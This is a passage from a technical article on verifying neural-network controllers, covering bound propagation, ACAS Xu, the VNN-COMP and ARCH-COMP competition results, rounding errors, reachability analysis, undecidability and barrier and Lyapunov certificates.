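on the same inputs, which caps the output at 0.5, much as a thruster has a maximum force. Suppose the postcondition is y ≤ 0.6. Intervals give an upper bound of 1. Linear propagation gives

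y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − α(x − 0.5)

The largest value of the right-hand side is 1 for α = 0, 1.5 for α = 1 and 0.75 for α = 0.5, which is the best choice. The bound of 0.75 is an improvement but still does not prove the property. If we split on the sign of x, y is 0 in the negative half. In the positive half, the first unit outputs x, so α = 1 gives y ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

Branch and bound repeats these steps automatically. The tool computes bounds and stops if they prove the property. Otherwise it searches for a counterexample. If it finds none, it splits the problem, either by the sign of one unit or by cutting the input region in two, and treats each part in the same way. α,β-CROWN, the most successful tool in recent years, uses gradient methods to choose good values of α, uses the assumed signs when computing the bounds, and processes many parts in parallel on a graphics processor.

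A verification tool is sound if it reports that a property holds only when it does, and complete if it settles every query given enough time. Interval and linear bounds are sound but incomplete, since they can fail to prove a true property. Branch and bound can be complete for ReLU networks, because a linear program gives an exact answer once the sign of every unit is fixed. In practice, even a complete tool may take too long and time out, which is not evidence for or against the property.

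### The ACAS Xu networks

The oldest benchmark in the field comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each of its 45 networks takes five numbers that describe the distance, angles and speeds of the aircraft and an intruder, and outputs a score for each of five possible pieces of advice: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers and about 13,000 parameters.

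Engineers who designed the system wrote the properties. Cordeiro and colleagues describe Property 3, which requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft. In the query for this property, the precondition gives a range for each of the five inputs, and the postcondition is that the output for "clear of conflict" is not the lowest.

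The competition benchmark has ten properties, four checked on all 45 networks and six on one network each, for a total of 186 queries. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original solving times ranged from seconds to days, and some queries never finished. In 2026 the time limit was 116 seconds, and three tools solved all 186 queries. α,β-CROWN typically needed less than three seconds per query, and about 13 seconds for one of the hardest. Newer hardware probably accounts for part of the improvement.

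Better algorithms account for much of the rest. The 2026 competition included SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that searches for counterexamples and computes linear bounds but never splits the problem into smaller cases. It proved 54 of the 139 true properties, while the leading tools, which do split, proved all 139.

The other 47 queries, about a quarter of the benchmark, have counterexamples, which means that the network violates the property. Some of these violations may not matter, because only later work extended the first four properties to all 45 networks. But even a network with 300 units and five inputs can evidently contain errors where its designers did not expect them.

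### Results from VNN-COMP

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verification tools every year since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules. The organisers run all tools on rented machines of equal cost. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the time limits within a benchmark should total no more than six hours. A correct answer earns 10 points, a timeout earns none and a wrong answer loses 150. The organisers then rescale the scores so that every benchmark counts equally.

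In 2025, seven verification tools competed on 16 main benchmarks and nine additional ones. α,β-CROWN came first on the main benchmarks with 1,567 of 1,600 possible points, followed by NeuralSAT with 1,430 and PyRAT with 1,228. The α,β-CROWN team had already won four times in a row by 2024, according to *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification* (Wyllie, 2024).

α,β-CROWN won again in July 2026, against 12 other tools. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 main instances, or 94%. Vibecheck was close behind with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and it combines most of the techniques described above.

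The largest network in both years was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties specified for it, but each concerns small changes to the pixels of a single image, so the proofs cover a tiny part of the possible inputs. The number of parameters is also a poor guide to difficulty. The same tool solved only 123 of 200 instances on a benchmark of vision transformers with at most 76,000 parameters. That benchmark excludes easy instances.

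Benchmarks drawn from control did well in 2026, at least with the best tools. The table gives the answers of α,β-CROWN, which solved every instance:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Violated | Tools that solved all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 3 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 203,000 | 4 | 59 | 1 | 9 |
| Safety certificates for nine control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
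| Stability of a quadrotor | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 2 |

The taxiing benchmark tests whether a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway stays close to a simpler linear model of itself. The last two benchmarks check certificates (explained in a later section) by combining the controller, the plant and the certificate into one network.

The quadrotor network is by far the smallest, yet most tools failed on it. PyRAT proved 15 of the 18 properties of VGG16 but solved only 8 of the 80 quadrotor instances, each by finding a violation. A query about a large region of states can be harder to answer than one about a slightly altered image, even if the network is 500,000 times smaller. The α,β-CROWN team also proposed the quadrotor benchmark, which may have given its tool an advantage.

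Developers see the benchmarks in advance and tune their tools to them, but an engineer with a new controller won't have tools tuned to it. König and colleagues therefore tested tools from a user's point of view on 79 image classifiers. They found that no tool was best on all problems and that different tools often solved different instances, so it makes sense to try several.

### Wrong answers and rounding errors

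Verification tools can have bugs. In the main part of the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or that lacked a valid counterexample. Agate had 955 such answers, mainly because of a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, α,β-CROWN had one, and Vibecheck had none.

If a tool wrongly reports that a property is violated, the error is easy to detect, because anyone can run the network on the supposed counterexample. A wrong "holds" is harder to detect because the organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they penalise it only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported that all 200 properties hold, 77 more than α,β-CROWN could prove, and received full points. ACT may use a better method for these networks. But it also gave ten wrong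 answers on other benchmarks, and the benchmark's designers had removed the transformer instances with easily found counterexamples, so a bug could have gone unnoticed.

One remedy is to make the tool output a proof that a second, simpler program can check. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, built such a checker and proved it sound. For each combination of signs, a proof can consist of a weighted sum of the constraints that gives an impossible statement such as 0 ≥ 1. Checking this sum takes only arithmetic, however difficult it was to find. VNN-COMP doesn't yet require such proofs, but its organisers name this as a long-term goal.

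Most proofs treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but a computer rounds after every operation. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 equals 0 when evaluated from left to right, because the first sum rounds back to 100,000,000. If the two large numbers cancel first, the answer is 1. Processors may add numbers in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on different machines. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another.

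The organisers changed the rules for 2026. A counterexample must satisfy the precondition exactly, and the organisers run the network on it in a fixed software environment. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the counterexample does not count against tools that reported "holds". Two contradictory answers can therefore both earn full points. This probably happened on a new benchmark for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front. α,β-CROWN answered all 50 queries and reported 16 violations, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported 17. α,β-CROWN must therefore have disagreed with each of them on at least one query, but none of the three lost points.

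An engineer can allow for rounding by proving a slightly stronger property. In the docking query, a proof that Fy ≥ 0.001 would cover rounding errors of up to 0.001 N, but the engineer would still have to show that the errors stay within that limit. Alternatively, the engineer can verify the program that runs on the controller, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) argues that existing neural network verification techniques cannot certify that such a program is free of faults. It provides 912 test problems written in C, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters, and uses them to evaluate eight general-purpose software verifiers.

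### Correct decisions and unsafe sequences

Even a correct proof of an input-output property covers only one decision at a time. Property 3 of ACAS Xu rules out the advice "clear of conflict" when an intruder is approaching head-on. A network that alternated between "strong left" and "strong right" would satisfy this property, but the aircraft might continue almost straight ahead.

The docking query has the same weakness. A network that never fires its thrusters passes it, and would pass the same query at any other distance, because zero thrust satisfies Fy ≥ 0. But the speed limit falls as the deputy approaches the chief. If the deputy starts 100 m ahead of the chief and coasts towards it at 0.39 m/s, it reaches the limit after about 19 seconds, 92.5 m away, and exceeds it from then on.

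## Checking controller and plant together over time

To detect a failure like the coasting deputy's, a proof has to cover many decisions and the motion between them. Reachability analysis does this for a set of starting states at once. It computes the reachable set, which contains every state the closed loop can be in at a given time, and checks whether that set overlaps the unsafe states.

### Pushing a set of states through the loop

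Computing the exact reachable set is generally intractable, so tools compute an over-approximation, a set that contains the true one and may be larger. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes the basic method, which over-approximates one step and then repeats:

1. Start with a set that contains every allowed starting state, such as a box with a range for each variable.
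2. Bound the network's output over that set, for example with the linear bounds from the previous section.
3. Push the set through the plant's equations, allowing every action within those bounds.
4. Compare the new set with the unsafe states, then return to the second step.

In the docking box from the previous section, the deputy is 95 to 105 m ahead of the chief and closing at 0.38 to 0.39 m/s. If the network's thrust over this box lies between 0.2 and 0.5 N in y and between −0.1 and 0.1 N in x, then one second later y lies between 94.6 and 104.6 m, vy between −0.373 and −0.338 m/s, and vx between about −0.019 and 0.018 m/s. The highest speed in the new box, 0.374 m/s, is below the lowest speed limit, 0.394 m/s, so every state in the box satisfies the rule at that moment. For a proof in continuous time, the tool also has to bound the states during that second.

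If none of the computed sets contains an unsafe state, the controller is safe from every starting state up to the last step. If one of the sets lies entirely inside a goal, that is enough to prove that the deputy reaches the goal. If a set overlaps the unsafe states, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may contain only states that the closed loop never enters.

### How errors grow

In this example, the width of the vy range grew from 0.01 to 0.035 m/s in one step. Some of that growth may not be real, because the calculation allows the fastest deputy to receive the weakest braking even if the network always brakes fast deputies harder.

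A stable system can appear to diverge if a verification tool ignores how the action depends on the state. Suppose a controller halves the velocity v at each step by applying the change u = −v/2. If v lies between −1 and 1, the new velocity lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A tool that tracks the ranges of v and u separately would add them and get −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps, the true range is about ±0.001, but the computed range is about ±58.

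Boxes cause errors even when the bounds on each variable are exact. Suppose the plant rotates the state 45° around the origin at each step, roughly as a pendulum does in the plane of position and velocity. A square of side 1 becomes tilted, and the smallest upright box around it has side √2. The next step tilts that box in turn, so the new upright box has side 2. After ten steps the side is (√2)¹⁰ = 32. The true set is still a square of side 1, so the box has 1,024 times its area.

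Zhang, Ruan and Xu (2023) write in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* that the wrapping effect appears after a few control steps when the output range from a tool for networks is simply fed into a tool for plants, even if both tools are precise on their own. According to Manganaris and colleagues, early closed-loop methods frequently had large errors.

### Taylor models, zonotopes and splitting

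A Taylor model reduces these errors by storing each variable as a polynomial in the starting state, plus an interval that covers the remaining error. In the example of the halved velocity, the tool would store v₁ = v₀/2, then v₂ = v₀/4, and the range would shrink as it should. If the plant contains sin x, the tool can replace it with x − x³/6 and add ±0.00026 to the interval, which covers the error for x between −0.5 and 0.5. The network needs a similar approximation. The intervals still accumulate from step to step, but they start much smaller than the full range of the variable.

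Zonotopes deal with rotation. A zonotope is the set of points

c + α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ + … + αₘgₘ

where c is the centre, the vectors g are called generators, and each α can take any value between −1 and 1. The square of side 1 has the generators (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5). A rotation, or any other linear map, only has to transform the centre and the generators, so the tilted square needs no box around it and the error after ten steps is zero. Nonlinear units are more expensive, because each one can add a generator for its approximation error. The docking network in the competition described below has 512 such units, which could add more than 20,000 generators over 40 decisions. Tools therefore merge generators from time to time, which enlarges the set again. Polynomial zonotopes also allow products such as α₁α₂ and can represent curved sets.

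Smaller starting sets help every method, because a smooth function is closer to a straight line over a short interval. Halving the interval cuts the error of a linear approximation to about a quarter. The tool can split the starting set, analyse each part and combine the results. However, halving every side of a box-shaped starting set gives 16 parts with four variables and 4,096 with twelve.

Zhang and colleagues' tool, DeepNNC, treats the state at time t as a function of the starting state and searches for the function's extremes, which avoids the errors that accumulate when working step by step. It needs a Lipschitz constant, a bound on how fast the function can change. This is the bound on diverging runs, described in the first section, that would turn simulations into a proof. For example, if the function equals 1.0 and 1.2 at two points 0.1 apart and changes by at most 5 per unit, it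 cannot fall below 1.1 − 5 × 0.1/2 = 0.85 between them. Zhang and colleagues prove that a finite constant exists, but their formula multiplies it by some factor at every control step, and a factor of 1.2 would increase it about 1,500-fold in 40 steps. DeepNNC uses estimates of local constants instead, and the result is unreliable if an estimate is too low.

### No method decides every case

Even with unlimited computing time, no algorithm can answer every question about a network in a control loop. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) proved this in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* by building a network that works as a two-counter machine, a simple kind of computer.

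The machine stores the current line number of its program and two counters, which are whole numbers with no upper limit. The last line of the program stops the machine. Every other line adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1 from a counter unless it is already 0, or jumps to another line if a counter is 0. Computer scientists have known since the 1960s that no algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether it ever stops.

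A ReLU network can carry out one step of the machine. It receives the line number p and the counters a and b, and outputs their next values. To recognise line 5, for example, it can compute

active = ReLU(1 − ReLU(p − 5) − ReLU(5 − p))

which is 1 if p is 5 and 0 for every other whole number. If line 5 adds 1 to the first counter, the new values are a + active and p + active. If line 5 instead jumps to line 9 when a is 0, the network computes

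jump = ReLU(active − a)

and outputs p + active + 3 × jump, which is 9 if a is 0 and 6 otherwise. The full network has a piece like this for each line of the program, and only the piece for the current line changes anything.

The plant copies the network's output into the next state. Running the closed loop therefore runs the machine, and the loop reaches the last line number exactly when the machine stops. No tool can always tell whether a closed loop reaches a given set of states, because such a tool would solve the halting problem. The theorem holds for networks with three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers, even with whole-number weights and a single starting state. Schilling and Zimmermann also give a version with one hidden layer, which needs more inputs and outputs and takes seven passes per step of the machine.

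The proof relies on runs of unlimited length. For a fixed number of steps, the question is decidable if the network uses ReLU units and the plant is linear or switches between several linear modes. If the starting set has flat faces, the set of reachable states after each step consists of finitely many, though possibly very many, pieces with flat faces, and a program can check each one. Checking one step, then two, then three will eventually find any violation that exists but will never end if there is none, so the problem without a step limit is called semi-decidable. Schilling and Zimmermann prove the same for a wider class of plants, those that a certain type of finite automaton can describe.

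The theorem therefore means only that no single method will succeed for every controller. It still allows a proof about the first 40 seconds of a docking approach, or a proof that a particular controller is safe forever. In practice, the difficulty is that errors and computing time grow.

### Collisions in the ACAS Xu prototype

The ACAS Xu networks from the previous section show why the closed loop matters. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that an aircraft following the networks' advice never has a near mid-air collision. They assumed favorable conditions, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows each advisory instantly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

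Their method starts from the collision states and works backwards. It divides these states into small parts and computes which states could have led to each part one second earlier. It then rounds those earlier states to a grid and runs the networks on the rounded values to see which would have produced the required advice. If the search reaches a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, it has found a collision that begins outside the system's range. If it runs out of earlier states, the system with rounded inputs is safe. Since the method only runs the networks, their size and design hardly matter, but the grid must not have too many points.

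The first attempt covered all speeds and divided the collision states into about 1.27 million parts. It usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the collisions also occurred with the original networks, without rounding. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into it. In another, the advice switched from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder jumped from −180° to 180°. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause.

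Bak and Tran then restricted the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and proved the rounded system safe in about 32 minutes, after checking 3.7 million cases. The proof does not cover the original networks, so an engineer who wants the guarantee has to build the rounding into the system. It also checks for collisions only once per second. The guarantee fails at slightly lower speeds, and Bak and Tran found a collision at 964 feet per second when using the original networks.

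Random simulation would probably have missed that case. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulations in which the aircraft start at different altitudes and converge. They found only about seven collisions across all the batches, none with the aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second.

### The 2026 competition

ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition, tests tools on complete control loops. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest results, for four tools and 12 benchmarks. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes. CROWN-Reach combines Taylor models for the plant with linear bounds for the network, and JuliaReach combines Taylor models with zonotopes. The fourth tool, immrax, uses intervals and polytopes (sets with flat faces). The networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers.

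The table shows the time in seconds that three of the tools needed for a proof on some of the benchmarks:

| Task | State variables | Duration | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 s | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Cart with a rotating weight | 4 | 20 s | 9.0 | 2.9 | 66 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 10 s | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 s | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
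| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | 1 s | undecided | 67 | 825 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | 33 | 3,466 | undecided |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 6 s | 412 | 135 | undecided |
| Navigation, set-based training | 4 | 6 s | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | undecided | no result | undecided |

All tools ran on the same hardware, but their developers chose the settings for each benchmark and had seen the same 12 benchmarks the year before. The times therefore show what experts can achieve on familiar problems. The outcomes were essentially the same as in 2025, when a fifth tool, NNV, also took part (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*). The main change was in speed, with JuliaReach's time for the double pendulum falling from 40 minutes to 14.

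The quadrotor task shows how much the choice of method matters. The drone has to climb to a height of about 1 m and stay within 6 cm of it, starting from positions and velocities that can each vary by 0.4 in either direction. CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 parts and took almost an hour, about 100 times as long as CORA. JuliaReach succeeded only when its developers reduced the variation to 0.004, which, with six varying quantities, shrinks the starting set to a trillionth of its original volume.

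CORA also reports a proof for a cart that balances a pole, but for a starting set with each side reduced to 40% of its original length, which leaves less than 3% of the volume. CROWN-Reach could not decide this task. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, so the analysis must pass through the network 500 times. Sasaki and colleagues suspect this high frequency makes the computed sets too large.

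### Why the docking controller remains unproved

The docking controller in the competition was trained by reinforcement learning and has two hidden layers of 256 units. The task is to prove that it obeys the speed limit for 40 seconds when x and y start between 70 and 106 m and each velocity starts between −0.28 and 0.28 m/s. Simulations suggest that it does, but no tool has proved it.

Sasaki and colleagues blame the speed limit, the only nonlinear specification in the competition. That can't be the whole explanation, because they also report that CORA's reachable set "explodes over time", and CORA computes this set without using the speed limit.

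The deputy can start only 0.007 m/s below the limit, which is probably part of the problem. If a tool could establish only that the thrust stays within 1 N, the range of each velocity would grow by 0.083 m/s on each side in the first second, 11 times that margin. JuliaReach did find a proof, in about seven seconds, when the maximum starting velocities were halved. This keeps only a quarter of the starting set but raises the smallest initial margin to 0.205 m/s, 28 times the original.

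The network's use of tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve, instead of ReLU may also matter. Tanh is curved everywhere, so a tanh unit contributes some error over any range of inputs, even where a ReLU unit would contribute none.

Even a proof for 40 seconds would cover only about an eighth of the 340-second approach from 100 m. Mandal and colleagues have proofs for smaller docking controllers, but those proofs use certificates, which the next section explains.

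### Training a controller that is easier to verify

In the navigation task, a robot has to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal after 6 seconds. The benchmark includes two networks, each with two hidden layers of 64 units. One was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the other with an algorithm that represented uncertainty about each state as a set and updated the weights using the whole set instead of a single point.

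CORA needed 412 seconds for the ordinary network and 2.3 seconds for the network trained on sets, a factor of about 180. CROWN-Reach was six times faster on the network trained on sets and split the starting set into 25 parts instead of 640. JuliaReach could verify only the network trained on sets. This is probably because training on sets discourages large changes in the action between neighbouring states, which keeps the bounds on the network's output narrow.

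The effect has the same direction for every tool run on both networks, but its size varies a lot. The benchmark has only one network of each kind, so chance in training may explain some of the difference.

### Violations and modelling assumptions

On some benchmarks the correct result is that the controller fails, which is as conclusive as a proof of safety. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all found violations for a simple aircraft model with 12 state variables, in 2 to 7 seconds. They also found violations for the "more robust" double-pendulum controller, which has to stay within a tighter range than the "less robust" one.

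Finding a violation often takes much less computation than finding a proof, because a single run is enough. JuliaReach started the aircraft with every variable at its highest value and found a violation within seven control periods. An ordinary simulation contains small numerical errors, so CORA and JuliaReach also compute a reachable set around the run to confirm that the violation is real.

Both proofs and violations depend on how the model represents the controller. In most of the tools' models, as in a real digital controller, the network acts at fixed intervals and the plant holds each action until the next one. But immrax models the network as reacting continuously, and with this model it found a violation for a single pendulum that the other three tools had proved safe. The results for attitude control are unclear, because the report's table lists a violation while its text describes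 a proof.

In a benchmark on vertical collision avoidance, the verification result depends on what is assumed about the pilot. The system advises the pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot can choose between several accelerations that comply. When the aircraft starts out descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach prove it safe if the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, but find a violation if the pilot always chooses the one that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder. The benchmark's original requirement covers every possible choice, so proving safety for the middle one does not establish it.

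### Newer methods

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) applies the branch-and-bound method from the previous section to the whole control loop. Its tool, CLIPPER, links copies of the network and the plant, one pair for each step, into a single computation, so that bounds can reflect how a late state depends on the starting state. CLIPPER can also split the set of states at an intermediate step. In two tests, this gave final sets 1.4 and 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting set into the same number of parts.

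CLIPPER was tested on discrete-time versions of 12 problems from the 2025 competition. It proved six of the eight specifications that appear to hold and computed reachable sets for the four that do not. On the unicycle it took 79 seconds, while an older tool that encodes the loop as a mixed-integer program took four and a half hours. Neither CLIPPER nor any other tool that could handle the quadrotor and docking tasks was able to decide them.

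In the discrete-time version, sampled runs suggest that the single pendulum and two of the cart controllers violate their specifications, although tools in the 2026 competition proved all three correct in continuous time. A proof for the discrete version is therefore weak evidence about the continuous system unless someone also bounds the difference between them.

Akinwande and colleagues found that most of the error in their bounds came from the plant, not the network. In the unicycle's network, only seven of the 500 ReLU units had an undetermined sign in the first pass. In the docking task, however, the plant is linear, so the error must come from the network's bounds and from the boxes CLIPPER uses to store its sets.

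Controllers that use camera images are even harder to verify. Akinwande and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Cai, Fan and Bak of an emergency braking system, in which a second network generates the camera image from the distance to the obstacle. The state has only two variables, distance and speed, and Cai, Fan and Bak divided the state space into 10,000 cells. Their analysis could follow at most three control steps, or 0.15 seconds, at once. For one controller, the analysis could not prove 3,868 of the cells safe, and simulation had not shown them to be unsafe.

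In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) compute reachable sets forwards from the start for most of the run and backwards from the unsafe states for the last few steps. If the forward and backward sets do not overlap and no earlier forward set contains an unsafe state, the system is safe. To prove that the system reaches a goal, they work backwards from the goal and look for states that are certain to lead there.

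On the unicycle task with the largest network tested, forward analysis alone took 2,928 seconds. FABRIC took 793 seconds to prove separately that the unicycle reaches its goal and that it avoids unsafe states. On the easier cart task, FABRIC's backward steps took more time than they saved. On attitude control, they made the proof of avoiding unsafe states up to 1.75 times faster but slowed the proof of reaching the goal, so proving both took up to twice as long as forward analysis alone.

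## Proving safety with certificates

Reachability analysis follows the closed loop step by step, so a longer flight requires more computation and produces larger errors. A certificate avoids both problems. It is a function on states, and if it passes certain single-step checks, every trace meets the specification, however long it runs.

### Inductive invariants and k-induction

The simplest certificate is a set of states. An inductive invariant is a set I with these properties:

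- Every starting state is in I.
- From every state in I, the closed loop moves to another state in I.
- No unsafe state is in I.

A trace starts in I and each step keeps it there, so it never reaches an unsafe state.

The difficulty is finding such a set. The set of all safe states is often not inductive because it includes irrecoverable states, such as a car being too close to an obstacle to stop. The smaller set given earlier, gap > v²/(2a), leaves these out and is inductive if the controller brakes in time. Controlled invariance, as defined earlier, requires only that some action keep the car in the set, but a proof about a learned controller must show that the action the network chooses does so.

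For docking, the speed limit is a natural candidate certificate. Mandal and colleagues describe a query that searches for a state within the limit from which the network's action leads to a state above it. If there is no such state, the speed rule holds forever. If there is one, the controller may still be safe, because the closed loop may never reach that state.

Looking at more than one step can rule out some of these false alarms. A proof by k-induction shows that a property P holds for the first k steps of every trace, and that whenever P has held for k steps in a row, it also holds at the next. Suppose the plant and controller together give

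next x = y, next y = x/2

with x and y both starting between −1 and 1, and let P be |x| ≤ 1. With k = 1 the proof fails, because the state x = 0, y = 5 satisfies P and leads to x = 5. With k = 2 it succeeds. If |x| ≤ 1 holds now and at the next step, then |y| ≤ 1 holds now, which rules out y = 5, and two steps from now x will be half its present value. The price is that the solver needs a copy of the controller network for every step.

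### Barrier functions

A barrier function B is a formula or neural network that describes an invariant. It is at least 0 on starting states and negative on unsafe states, and no trace can pass from B ≥ 0 to B < 0. (Some researchers reverse the signs.) In discrete time, the check must cover every state with B ≥ 0, since a single step could jump across the boundary. In continuous time, a trace can leave the region B ≥ 0 only by crossing the boundary, so the check only needs to show that B increases along the trace wherever B = 0.

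Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, work through an example in which a language model proposes both the barrier and the controller. The plant is

rate of x₁ = x₂ + u₁

rate of x₂ = −0.3x₁ − 0.2(1 + cos x₁)x₂ − 0.1x₁³ + u₂

Traces start within 0.6 of the origin, and the unsafe states form a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). The model proposed the controller u₁ = −x₁/(1 + x₁²), u₂ = −x₂/(1 + x₂²) and the barrier

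B = 1 − x₁² − x₂²

B is at least 0.64 on the starting states. The unsafe disc comes no closer to the origin than 1.83, so B is negative there. What remains is the circle of radius 1, where B = 0 and its rate of change is

2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²) − (1.4 − 0.2x₁²)x₁x₂ + 0.4(1 + cos x₁)x₂²

On this circle the two fractions add up to at least 1, the term with x₁x₂ is at least −0.7, and the cosine term is never negative. B therefore increases at a rate of at least 0.3, and no trace leaves the disc.

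Proving this by hand takes a few lines, but the only suitable automatic solver timed out after 30 seconds because of the cosine and the unbounded state space. The language model then proved it on the third attempt in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

A control barrier function meets a weaker condition. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function B for which, in each state with B ≥ 0, at least one allowed action keeps B from falling too fast. Such a function proves that a safe controller exists, but a given learned controller may not choose that action. The next section explains how these functions can filter actions during operation.

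### Lyapunov functions

A barrier function does not prove that a system converges to a target state. To prove that, engineers use a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreases along every trace. The energy of a pendulum with friction behaves roughly like this, and the pendulum comes to rest. If the conditions hold throughout a set {V ≤ c} that traces cannot leave, then every trace that starts in the set converges to the target, so the set is part of the target's region of attraction.

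A system can converge to a goal state without ever reaching it. If the next state is always 0.9x, then V = |x| falls by 10% at every step, but x never reaches zero. Without further assumptions, a falling V may not even approach zero. For example, it could take the values 2, 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and so on, and never drop below 1. A task such as docking therefore needs a goal region larger than a single point and a minimum decrease in V per step.

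### Reach-while-avoid certificates

Mandal and colleagues combine the two ideas for tasks in which the system has to reach a goal and avoid unsafe states on the way. Their certificate is a function V with a lower bound, together with numbers α > β and ε > 0, that meets three conditions:

| Condition | Where it applies | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Every starting state | V(x) ≤ β |
| Decrease | Every state outside the goal with V(x) ≤ β | V(x) − V(next state) ≥ ε |
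| Unsafe | Every unsafe state | V(x) ≥ α |

By the start condition, every trace begins with V at most β. Until the trace reaches the goal, the decrease condition lowers V by at least ε at each step, so V stays at or below β. Unsafe states have a V of at least α, which is greater than β, so the trace cannot enter one before it reaches the goal. The trace must eventually reach the goal, because after t steps outside it V would be at most β − tε, which falls below V's lower bound when t is large enough.

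For example, suppose a loop moves the state from x to 0.9x, with starting states |x| ≤ 1, goal |x| ≤ 0.1 and unsafe states |x| ≥ 2. Let V = |x|, β = 1, α = 2 and ε = 0.01. The start and unsafe conditions follow directly from these choices. The decrease condition also holds, because outside the goal V falls by 0.1|x|, which is more than 0.01.

The certificate also limits how many steps a trace can take to reach the goal. V starts at 1 or less and is above 0.1 outside the goal, so it can fall by 0.01 fewer than 90 times before the trace gets there. Every trace therefore reaches the goal within 90 steps. The true worst case is 22, since 0.9²¹ is 0.109 and 0.9²² is 0.098. The bound is loose because V falls by 0.1 in the first step from x = 1, but the proof counts only 0.01 of that. Using the logarithm of |x| as the certificate gives exactly 22 steps, because it falls by 0.105 at every step and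 has to fall by at most 2.303 in all.

In the docking proofs, β is 1, ε is 10⁻⁷, and V is fixed at −10 in the goal. If V never went below −10 elsewhere, the certificate would guarantee docking within 110 million steps, or about three and a half years at one step per second, whereas simulated dockings usually take about 50 steps. The proof shows that the deputy eventually docks, but an engineer with a limited fuel supply would need a separate proof that it docks by a useful deadline.

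The conditions also don't restrict what the system does after it reaches the goal. A deputy that docks and then drifts away too fast can still satisfy them.

### Training against counterexamples

For a neural controller, nobody can usually guess V, so researchers train a second network to serve as the certificate. A method called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis alternates between training and proof. In the version by Mandal and colleagues, it works as follows:

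1. Train an initial controller with reinforcement learning.
2. Train the controller and the certificate together until every sampled state meets the conditions with a small margin.
3. Ask a solver for network queries, here Marabou, to find any state in the whole region that violates a condition.
4. If it finds one, add several nearby states to the training data and return to step 2. If none exists, the proof is complete.

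The training loss in step 2 adds up the violations. For the decrease condition, each sampled state contributes

ReLU(V(next state) − V(x) + ε + δ)

which is zero once V falls by at least ε + δ. Here δ is the margin. The training aimed for a fall of 0.0001, and the solver then only had to confirm a fall of 10⁻⁷. This is about the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers near 1, so rounding in the controller could cancel a fall that small.

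The query for the decrease condition contains one copy of the controller, which has 40 hidden units, and two copies of the certificate, which has 60. The total is 160 ReLU units, regardless of the flight's length. A query that copied the controller for each step of a 50-step flight would contain 2,000.

Step 2 also changes the controller, so the final proof applies to the retrained network, not the one that reinforcement learning produced. An engineer who must keep a particular controller could train only the certificate, but if that controller is unsafe, no certificate for it exists.

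The loop may also never finish. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tried it without a good starting point on a cart that balances a pole, and it never produced a certificate they could verify. It succeeded every time after they added an earlier training stage, which sampled states both inside and outside the current estimate of the region of attraction. By the end, that region filled less than 1% of the training domain, so almost all purely random samples would have fallen outside it.

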